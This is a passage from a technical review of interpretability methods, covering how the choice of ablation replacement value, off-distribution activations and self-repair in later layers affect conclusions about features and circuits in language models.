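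Even with a named dataset, the averaging needs care. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position. Because the prompts differed in length, few reached the last positions, and the "mean" at the final position would have been the activation from the longest prompt. They pooled the later positions so that the average would not identify a particular prompt.

### How far the choice changes published results

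Miller and colleagues re-examined three published circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and often the connections between them, that supposedly performs a task. Researchers usually test its sufficiency by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much performance remains. Miller and colleagues identify six choices in such a test:

- the size of the units, such as heads, neurons or SAE features
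- whether to ablate whole units, single connections between them, or entire paths from input to output
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the signal on a normal input or restore it on an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The best-known of the three circuits is for a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with means over prompts that contained three unrelated names, and reported that 87% of the logit difference between the two names remained. When Miller and colleagues used resampled values from the same kind of prompt, the score was lower. Averaging over more prompts raised it. Ablating connections instead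 of whole components, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, gave a median well above 100%, which means that the logit difference in favor of the right name was typically larger in the isolated circuit than in the full model. Miller and colleagues argue that the original researchers might have found a different circuit if they had used a different method.

Another circuit retrieves which of three sports an athlete plays. When the experimenters replaced all the activations with their means, the model's accuracy was about 33%, which is chance. When they used activations from athletes in other sports instead, accuracy was 0%, because those activations led the model to a wrong answer.

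A tiny transformer gives a cleaner demonstration because it was compiled from a known program instead of trained. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the token positions, which are the same for every text. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. An earlier study scored three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, even though the algorithms used or approximated resampling, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit and had all three ablate connections, each recovered it perfectly.

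Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. For the names example, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the circuit should include only what determines which name it outputs.

### Comparisons that involve SAE features

The choice of replacement value can also change which component seems to drive a feature. An experiment from May 2026 studied a feature that responded strongly to repeated words, from an SAE with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The experimenter ablated the layer's attention heads one at a time and measured the feature's strength on 2,000 prompts of the form "A B … A", where the correct next token is B.

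| Head ablated | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 looks like the feature's main source. Under mean ablation, none of these heads looks like a source. Head 2 has the largest effect, but ablating it makes the feature stronger.

The experimenter attributed the disagreement to the unnatural state that zero ablation creates, since a head never outputs exactly zero in normal use. A simpler explanation may be that head 3 adds about the same amount to the feature on every prompt, in which case zero ablation removes this constant amount and mean ablation keeps it. The means also came from the same prompts, which all contained a repeated word, so they may still have carried the signal of repetition. Averaging over prompts without repetitions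 would test this. The experiment covers one feature in one layer and doesn't include resampling, so it can't show how common such reversals are.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs from several random seeds for each of ten language models. They ranked features by how much ablating each one worsened the model's predictions, then measured what percentage of the top 50 had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in an SAE from another seed. The table gives these percentages for four of the models.

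| Ablation used for the ranking | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5% | 39.5% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Mean | 4.0% | 39.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| Resample everywhere | 4.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 92.5% |
| Resample only where the feature is active | 83.0% | 96.5% | 27.5% | 92.5% |
| All features evaluated for resampling | 46.6% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 65.7% |

Zero and mean ablation give similar results, as one would expect if most features have averages close to zero. Results differ far more between the two kinds of resampling. The first draws from all of a feature's recorded values, including zeros, so it can switch the feature off where it was active and on where it was not. The second leaves inactive features unchanged and replaces each active value with another active value. In GPT-2, switching from the first to the second raised the share of top features with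 a match from 4% to 83%.

These percentages measure how reproducible the ranking is, not how large the effects are. Delisle and Tan trace the low values to a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the affected models. The SAE builds this direction from several features whose other parts cancel out, and it uses different features from seed to seed. Removing one upsets the cancellation, which makes that feature look important. Exchanging one active value for another probably preserves more of the balance, because the new strength is often similar to the old one. This works less well in some models. In Pythia-1.4B, the top features still had fewer matches than the average feature. Even so, two experiments both called "resample ablation" can select different features.

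Some conclusions hold across different replacement values. *Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their influence on recalling facts. The first layer's MLP ranked highest whether the experimenters replaced activations with zeros, means or values from another prompt.

A shortlist of important components made for one replacement value may not be good for another. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that were good at finding important components under interchange interventions did much worse under zero ablation. The gradient estimate in the previous section also depends on the edit, so Guo and colleagues define separate edits for zero and mean ablation.

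### The arguments for resampling and for optimal ablation

"Causal Scrubbing", which introduces a method for testing a complete hypothesis about a mechanism, recommends resampling over mean ablation when the claim is that a component doesn't matter. If the component doesn't matter, its value from any other input should work equally well. The mean, however, may be a value the component never takes, like the 2 in the worked example. Training has not constrained the model's response to such a value, so measured performance can rise or fall. For example, a model might give larger answers when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then improve accuracy on inputs where the model's answers are too low and reduce it where they are too high.

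They also argue that replacing a component's output with a constant can hide the model's dependence on that component. Suppose a model has a backup module that takes over whenever the main module outputs zero. Zero ablation activates the backup, so performance barely changes and the main module looks unimportant. A resampled value does not activate the backup, so performance falls.

Li and Janson reply that resampling inserts information as well as deleting it. They call the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". For example, a model might have only two possible inputs, each with its own correct label, and one component that tells them apart. If the model loses the component's information, it can do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the model is certain of the wrong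 label and the loss is infinite. The 0% result for the sports circuit is a real case of the same problem.

A resampled value can also conflict with the rest of the activation, because values that each occur naturally may never occur together. Li and Janson add that the neurons in a layer almost determine one another's values, so nearly any intervention creates an unnatural combination.

This objection matters less for causal scrubbing, which tests the claim that a component is irrelevant. If the claim is true, false information in the component should not hurt the model's performance. Resampling is therefore a demanding test of irrelevance, but it can exaggerate a component's importance.

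Li and Janson propose optimal ablation for measuring importance. It uses the constant replacement with the lowest average loss, because they want to isolate the harm from losing information and keep other damage to a minimum. They prove that no input-independent replacement can have a lower average loss, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture's average loss can't be lower than that of its best member. They attribute any loss above this minimum to spoofing.

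Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the names task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. Optimal ablation gives a lower loss by definition, so these ratios show the size of the gap but not that optimal ablation is the right measure. Better evidence comes from comparing each ablation method's ranking of components with the ranking from interchange interventions that changed only the names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. This comparison assumes that the interchange ranking is a good standard. Li and Janson think it was probably the best of the earlier measures, but it requires well-matched pairs of prompts, which are hard to construct for many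 behaviours.

The main objection to optimal ablation is that a constant chosen to preserve performance may activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely on complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. Their reply is not entirely convincing, because earlier work has found components that compensate for an ablated one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses on one scale, cites several such findings. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because a component may have no value that is neutral between inputs.

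The best constant is also harder to use for SAE features because it depends on the dataset, the loss and what else the experimenter ablates. Finding it takes a separate optimisation for each feature or set, and dictionaries have thousands of features. The best constant may also leave the feature active, as in the worked example, where the optimal strength is 2.5. Ablating to that value wouldn't show whether a model would still give a deceptive answer with its deception feature off. Zero ablation tests that directly. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation on attention heads for a similar reason, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal, not as a faithful estimate of what they normally contribute.

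### What a paper needs to report

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and consider exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform. For an ablated SAE feature, the description needs to include more than the replacement rule. In the worked example, "ablating the feature lowered the output" could describe a fall of 3, 2 or 1.5.

Unless the replacement value is zero, readers need to know which dataset it came from, how large that dataset is and how often the feature is active in it. For a mean, the paper should also say whether the researchers averaged over all token positions together or over each one separately. For resampling, it should give the number of draws and say whether inactive features stayed inactive. If the experiment changed several features at once, readers also need to know whether the new values came from the same input, because values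 drawn separately can form combinations that never occur. For an optimal constant, the paper should name the loss and say whether the researchers fitted the constant on different prompts from those they tested.

Whichever replacement rule they use, researchers also choose whether to keep the error term in the activation and, if not, whether to use the full reconstruction as the baseline. They decide which token positions to change, including whether to change the first. Li and Janson left the first position unchanged because it holds the same padding token in every prompt, and attention heads may read from it when no other token gives a strong signal.

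Repeating the ablation with a different replacement value takes little extra work and can help explain the result. If zero ablation has a large effect and mean ablation a small one, the model may depend on the feature's usual level across the dataset rather than on how it varies between inputs. One test is to recompute the mean over a broader dataset that includes many inputs without the feature. If the explanation is right, mean ablation should then have an effect closer to that of zero ablation.

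## Activations the model never produces on its own

Changing one feature leaves the rest of the activation as it was, so the result can be a combination of values that no ordinary text produces. This can happen even when the replacement value comes from a real input, as in resample ablation. The model's response to such an off-distribution activation may be a poor guide to how it works on ordinary text.

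### How a small edit leaves the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this in two dimensions. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, and build a new activation from the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other. The result is c + (u₁, v₂), and its distance from the centre is

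√(u₁² + v₂²)

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original points lie on the edge of the disc, but the new point is √2 × r from the center, about 41% farther out than the edge.

The proof shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that they are common. Swapping a coordinate between two points picked at random from a filled disc gives a point outside the disc about one time in ten. If the natural points lie only on the circle, almost every swap gives a point off it. Grant and colleagues also show that the only convex shapes that contain the result of every swap are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, where each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are. Features in a language model are not independent in this way. For example, ablating the California feature in the Kobe Bryant prompt left the features for Los Angeles and the Lakers active, a combination that ordinary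 text may rarely produce.

Grant and colleagues then looked for the effect in language models, using three methods:

- mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions
- full SAE reconstruction, without the error term
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction or set of directions so that an interchange intervention along it produces the output that a hypothesis predicts

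Grant and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far one set of points has to move to match another. With all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid. The SAE result also doesn't measure how far the activation moves when an experimenter subtracts one feature and keeps the error term.

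### Whether reconstruction errors do special damage

Early evidence suggested that dropping the error term changed the model's output more than the error's size implied. In one experiment, replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much, in every layer, as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. Shrinkage did not explain the gap.

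Later work suggests that the random points were a poor standard of comparison. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards different targets and recorded where the output changed most sharply. On average, this happened at step 41.1 when the target was another natural activation, 41.5 when it was an SAE reconstruction of one, and 52.5 when it was a random activation. So the model is less sensitive to random directions than to those in which its activations vary, and it responds to reconstructions much as it does to natural activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used a random baseline that accounts for how activations covary, and the errors of standard SAEs then had effects close to that baseline.

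According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the SAE's error vector and over 90% of its length. Dropping the error term therefore differs from adding random noise, and it may change the activation in similar ways from one input to the next. Researchers also can't avoid the problem simply by choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3-1B on three behaviours. The correlation between reconstruction error and mistakes about the sign of features' joint effects was between −0.11 and −0.01, so better reconstruction did not go with fewer mistakes.

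### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An off-distribution activation doesn't always mislead. Let v be the part of an edit that takes an activation away from the natural range, and let ψ(x) be the output that the later layers compute from activation x. Grant and colleagues call the divergence harmless for many purposes if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

for every natural activation x under study. The simplest case is a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, with Wv = 0. Adding v then makes no difference to the result.

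Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. An edit may leave the final output unchanged but alter an intermediate calculation, which matters if the claim is about that calculation. Harm can also depend on the size of the divergence. End-to-end SAEs, trained to preserve the model's output and not just its activations, tend to make large errors that have little effect on the output. When *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* extended these errors beyond a length of about 50, the effect rose steeply.

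Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. They build a small example in which an activation of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network chooses class A if the outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. One class A activation turns on the first unit and the other turns on the second, while neither class B activation turns on any unit.

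To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the class averages. In one case, this edit activates the first unit, as a natural A activation can. In the other, it activates only the third unit, which no natural activation does. The network chooses A both times, so both edits look successful if judged by the outputs alone.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A activations, and the network no longer chooses A. They take this to confirm that the effect came from the divergence. The check is weaker evidence than it appears, because it also cancels the edit that worked through a normal unit. It moves both edited activations to the same point, the average of the two natural A activations, which the network doesn't classify as A.

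A pernicious divergence can also change behaviour only in contexts that the experimenter didn't test. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. After the edit that activates the third unit, the network chooses A when the number is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. On natural activations, the network chooses C only when the number exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low values would see the edit turn B into A but miss that it also lowers the threshold for choosing C.

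### A unit that never fires naturally

Ablation can open a hidden pathway too. Suppose two features have strengths a and b that are equal on every natural input, and the later layers compute

output = b − 2 max(0, b − a)

On natural inputs, a and b are always equal, so the unit max(0, b − a) never fires and the output equals b. The table shows the effects of ablation for an input where both strengths are 1.

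| Ablation | a | b | Occurs naturally | Unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Feature a | 0 | 1 | No | 1 | −1 |
| Feature b | 1 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Ablating a lowers the output by 2, twice as much as ablating both features. Replacing a with any value below 1, not just zero, makes the unit fire. Ablating b also creates an unnatural pair, but the unit doesn't fire and the output is the same as for the natural pair (0, 0).

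On one reading, the model simply copies b, and the effect of a is an artefact of the experimenter's intervention, which produced the result of −1. Deleting the unit would leave the output unchanged on every natural input, and the network would then not use a at all.

The other reading is that a has a real role, which is to keep the unit inactive. If a were absent and everything else stayed the same, the output would be −1, so a meets the definition of causal necessity for an output of 1. This dependence comes from the unit and its weights, which are part of the model, rather than from the ablation.

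Both readings fit all the facts. The ablation supports the claim that the output depends on a when b is held fixed, but not the claim that the model normally computes its output from a. The first reading is enough to predict the output on natural inputs. The second matters when a and b might differ, such as on unusual prompts or after further training. It also matters if someone proposes removing a from a deployed model, because the model would then output −1.

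Searching for inputs on which b exceeds a can help decide between the readings. If the researchers find one, the unit has a natural use. If they search widely and find none, the artefact reading becomes more plausible, though they can't rule out every input. Grant and colleagues give a similar example, in which two numbers that always cancel seem important when the experimenter changes only one. They think such exact balance is unlikely in practical models, but say it could arise when the inputs vary in only a few directions.

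### The subspace illusion

The best-known argument about hidden pathways concerns interchange interventions along a learned direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain it with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is always zero on natural inputs, but changing it would change the output.

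Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches in values from a run with input 5. Patching the third number changes the output to 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two numbers, gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch takes the difference between the two runs in the first number, which the output doesn't use, and adds half of it to the second number, which is the same for all natural inputs. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network stores x in this direction.

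Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the names task from the previous section. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which name came first, both in the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They tested each direction on sentences with new names and templates. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

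| What the experimenters patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that cannot affect the MLP's output. The MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. No direction in the residual stream is fully disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues treated the part that three important attention heads don't read as disconnected. Removing the disconnected part took away most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual-stream direction's. They conclude that the MLP patch works mostly by activating a dormant pathway.

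They also consider whether the MLP contains two directions that both carry the name position and normally cancel each other. They can't rule this out, but think it is less likely. They found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so its existence doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They also argue that such a direction should exist in nearly any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

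Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Natural activations usually vary along some directions that later layers don't use, so even a good direction for a concept can have a disconnected part. They apply the test to the third number in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer. Removing its disconnected part makes the patch change the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction also fails the test.

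This result depends on how the direction is scaled. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length one, which returns the output to 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 when treated this way, because the toy network has a single output and only one direction affects it. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in the toy network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

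Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so one component that moves the logit difference by almost half is significant even if it rarely changes the answer. Their second experiment, on factual recall, is more open to criticism because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may not work for any others.

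The two sides agree on more than their titles imply. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the names task, the direction they found changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also expect the MLP effect to be common, but describe it as a fact about the geometry of activations. Neither paper gives a good reason to believe that GPT-2 normally uses this MLP to carry the name position.

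Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) that every learned direction be compared with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect. If this additivity holds approximately for the MLP in the table, the rest of its activation must offset the learned direction by about 55 percentage points.

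Much of the excess comes from how researchers train the direction. DAS training usually rewards a larger effect without limit. On a film-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a learned direction just before the output and got three times the effect of changing the whole input. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, it came close to that effect across fourteen models. Even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than the whole activation, so its 140.7% may partly result from training.

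SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output, so SAE features are less prone to this problem. The problem can return if researchers search thousands of features for the one with the largest effect. An SAE feature can also combine an informative part with a dormant one, because its encoder weights are separate from its direction.

### Checking for divergence and reducing it

A simple precaution is to measure how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Ordinary distance is a poor measure when features are correlated. The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account:

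D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the natural activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how their coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1 and 14. The second point is unusual because the coordinates rarely have opposite signs. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, researchers need more than 4,096 natural activations to estimate a Σ that has an inverse, unless they add a correction.

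*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) includes this check in a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patched activations that are far from natural data, then labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. The size of the effect is not enough to settle what a result means, because a large effect may reflect the real dependence that the experiment was designed to find, and a patch with a small effect may still change the model's behavior in contexts that were not tested.

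Grant and colleagues propose a more direct procedure. It estimates the natural range around an edited activation from its nearest natural neighbours, and defines v as the gap between the activation and that range. It then adds v to many natural activations and checks whether the output changes. In the example with two equal features, ablating a gives (0, 1) and the nearest natural point is (0.5, 0.5), so v is (−0.5, 0.5). Adding v to the natural point (1, 1) gives (0.5, 1.5) and changes the output from 1 to −0.5, so the procedure correctly classifies the divergence as harmful. Grant and colleagues warn that the procedure is approximate and can miss dormant changes, since no one can test every context.

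Grant and colleagues also try to prevent divergence during training, with a penalty they call the counterfactual latent loss. For each interchange intervention, they collect natural activations in which the variables of interest have the values that the edited activation should have, and average them. The loss penalises differences in position or direction between the edited activation and this average. When they added the loss to DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters and gave it a small weight, the edited activations moved closer to natural ones and the interventions stayed as accurate as before.

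One experiment, on an artificial task with ten classes and two relevant dimensions, compared ordinary DAS training with training on only a version of the penalty. Training on the penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99% with both methods. Directions trained with the penalty also worked better on a new set of classes. Over 30 training runs, distance from natural activations accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. Those runs used different training losses, so the comparison can't show that the distance itself caused the differences in accuracy.

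The method requires labelled examples of the right combinations of values, and these examples can be scarce. For the language model, Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable text for each intervention. The penalty also cannot be used directly in a plain feature ablation, because setting a feature's strength to zero involves no training.

### Why being close to natural data is not enough

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways without removing it. For instance, if the factor in the example with two equal features is 200 instead of 2, the output is b − 200 max(0, b − a). Lowering a from 1 to 0.99, instead of ablating it, then drops the output from 1 to −1, even though the edited pair is only 0.007 from the nearest natural pair. This edit would pass a distance check with any reasonable tolerance. The change in output depends on how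 strongly the later layers respond to the gap between a and b, which distance at the edited layer doesn't measure.

Grant and colleagues suggest recording which units in the later layers become active only after the edit, which would reveal the unit in this example. This check is harder to apply in language models whose units have no sharp boundary between on and off. A newly active unit may also be a backup that the model uses on other inputs.

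A natural activation can still support the wrong conclusion. Ablating both a and b gives the natural pair (0, 0) and lowers the output from 1 to 0. This shows that the output depends on the pair, but not that the model reads b rather than a. Only an edit that makes a and b differ can show that, and every such edit is off-distribution here because the two never differ naturally. Forbidding all unnatural activations would therefore rule out some experiments that can tell correlated features apart.

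Distance checks also usually cover only one layer and one token position at a time. An edited activation may be typical of its position but conflict with the rest of the text. If an experimenter edits the activation at one token to represent Texas instead of California, the new activation may be normal for that position, while the activations at other tokens still represent Los Angeles and the Lakers. Later attention heads receive a combination that no single input would produce, and a distance check at the edited token would not detect it.

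## How the rest of the network responds to an ablation

Ablating a feature changes the input to every later layer, which changes those layers' outputs. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of the feature with these later changes. The changes can partly offset the loss, so a small effect doesn't show that a feature or component contributed nothing.

### Two ways for an effect to disappear

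Suppose a model's output is max(a, b), the larger of two components' values, and both values are 10. Removing either component leaves the output at 10, but removing both lowers it to 0. Each component is sufficient to produce the output of 10, so neither is causally necessary on its own, though at least one of them is needed. An experimenter who ablated the components only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither has a role.

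Suppose one component adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, and a later component subtracts 60% of whatever the first one adds. Together they contribute 4. Removing the first component also reduces the later subtraction from 6 to 0, so the logit falls by 4 rather than 10.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the direct effect of an ablation from its total effect. The direct effect is the change in the output when all other components keep their original values, and in this example it is −10. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change when later components can respond, and here it is −4. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct contribution, which here is −4 − (−10) = 6.

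Redundancy can also make an ablation and an interchange intervention give different results, even if no other component responds to either. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows why in an idealised model. An interchange intervention changes the output by the difference between a component's contributions on two inputs, while an ablation changes it by the component's whole contribution on one input.

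For example, suppose a model adds the values of two components and answers "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" if it is negative. Each component contributes 3 on one input and −1 on another, so the sums are 6 and −2. Ablating either component leaves sums of 3 and −1, so neither answer changes. But replacing either component's value on the second input with its value from the first raises the second sum from −2 to 2 and flips the answer. This interchange shows that either component can decide the answer, even though ablation shows that the model can do without either one.

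### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small on the names task. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) removed all three, and the logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, called backup name movers, made up for much of the loss as their combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

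The researchers who discovered the backup heads suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with resampled values, using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". In one example, ablating layer 18 caused layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

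Late MLP layers also responded, lowering the logit of the most likely token less after the ablation than they did in the intact model. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary training text instead of one task. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation.

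One partial explanation is normalization. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and everything that remains has a larger effect:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × L + (S/S′) × Δc

Here L is the original logit, Δc is the change in the head's direct contribution, and S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. If L is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, even though no later component has changed its output.

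Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head contributes most. They treat the figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values. The effect of normalization also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalization divisor shrank on all of these tokens when the output was set to zero and on 91% of them when it was resampled.

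The other partial explanation is that a few neurons in the last MLP layer normally subtract from the answer that the head supports, and subtract less after the ablation, like the later component in the example with 10 and 6. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons responded on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

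They also argue that self-repair only slightly hinders the search for circuits. The search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that they still rank highest even when ablation greatly underestimates their importance. The argument is weaker for borderline components and for narrow tasks in which repair can be complete.

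### Measuring the response at several doses

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, argues that self-repair does have a single explanation. According to the paper, later components respond to an ablation because the weights already connect them to the ablated component, usually so that they oppose its effect. The damage only reveals this response. A single ablation can't test this explanation because it compares only two states. A component that switches on once the damage is severe enough can look the same as one that responds in proportion to the damage. Distinguishing them requires measuring the response at intermediate amounts of damage.

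In the experiments, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B classified statements as true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, accounted for just over half of the total effect on the classification.

Suppose a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. With m for the average of the two and Δ = a′ − a, the experimenters set the neuron to

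a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original value, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. At λ = 0 it is halfway between, so it no longer helps to tell the two statements apart.

If the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then doses of 1, 0 and −1 set it to 6, 4 and 2. Any other replacement value also corresponds to a dose, so setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2 for this pair, well past the false statement's value. For a pair with activations of 6 and 5, it is a dose of −11. An experimenter who always uses zero ablation therefore gives different pairs very different doses without choosing them.

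To measure what a later unit contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the unit's value with the one it takes on the partner statement, where they had changed the core by the matching amount. The unit's contribution E is the resulting fall in the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one. A negative E means that the unit works against the right verdict. Their proposed law is

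E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution at the midpoint, fitted separately for true and false statements, and γ is a fixed slope. A unit is a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay, which passes on the core's signal, if γ is positive.

One counterweight in Qwen has an own value of −1.79, averaged over the two kinds of statement, and a slope of −1.16. According to the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 2.95 logits in the original model, by 1.79 when the core is at the midpoint, and by 0.63 when the core has its partner's value. The unit works against the right verdict in all three cases, although someone who compared only the first and last figures could describe it as compensating by 2.3 logits.

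Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. A nonzero slope shows that a unit responds but not that its response is linear. To test linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions accounted for 65% of the variance in Mistral, 91% in Llama, and amounts in between for the other two models.

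Since ½ and −½ lie between the doses used for the fit, any smooth curve would predict the measurements there fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues report that a quadratic curve predicted them better than the line did, and so did joining neighbouring measurements. The results are evidence against the idea that a unit stays unchanged until the damage reaches a fixed threshold. They are weaker evidence against thresholds that vary, because each measurement is an average over hundreds of statement pairs, and units that switch on at different doses for different pairs could produce a nearly straight average.

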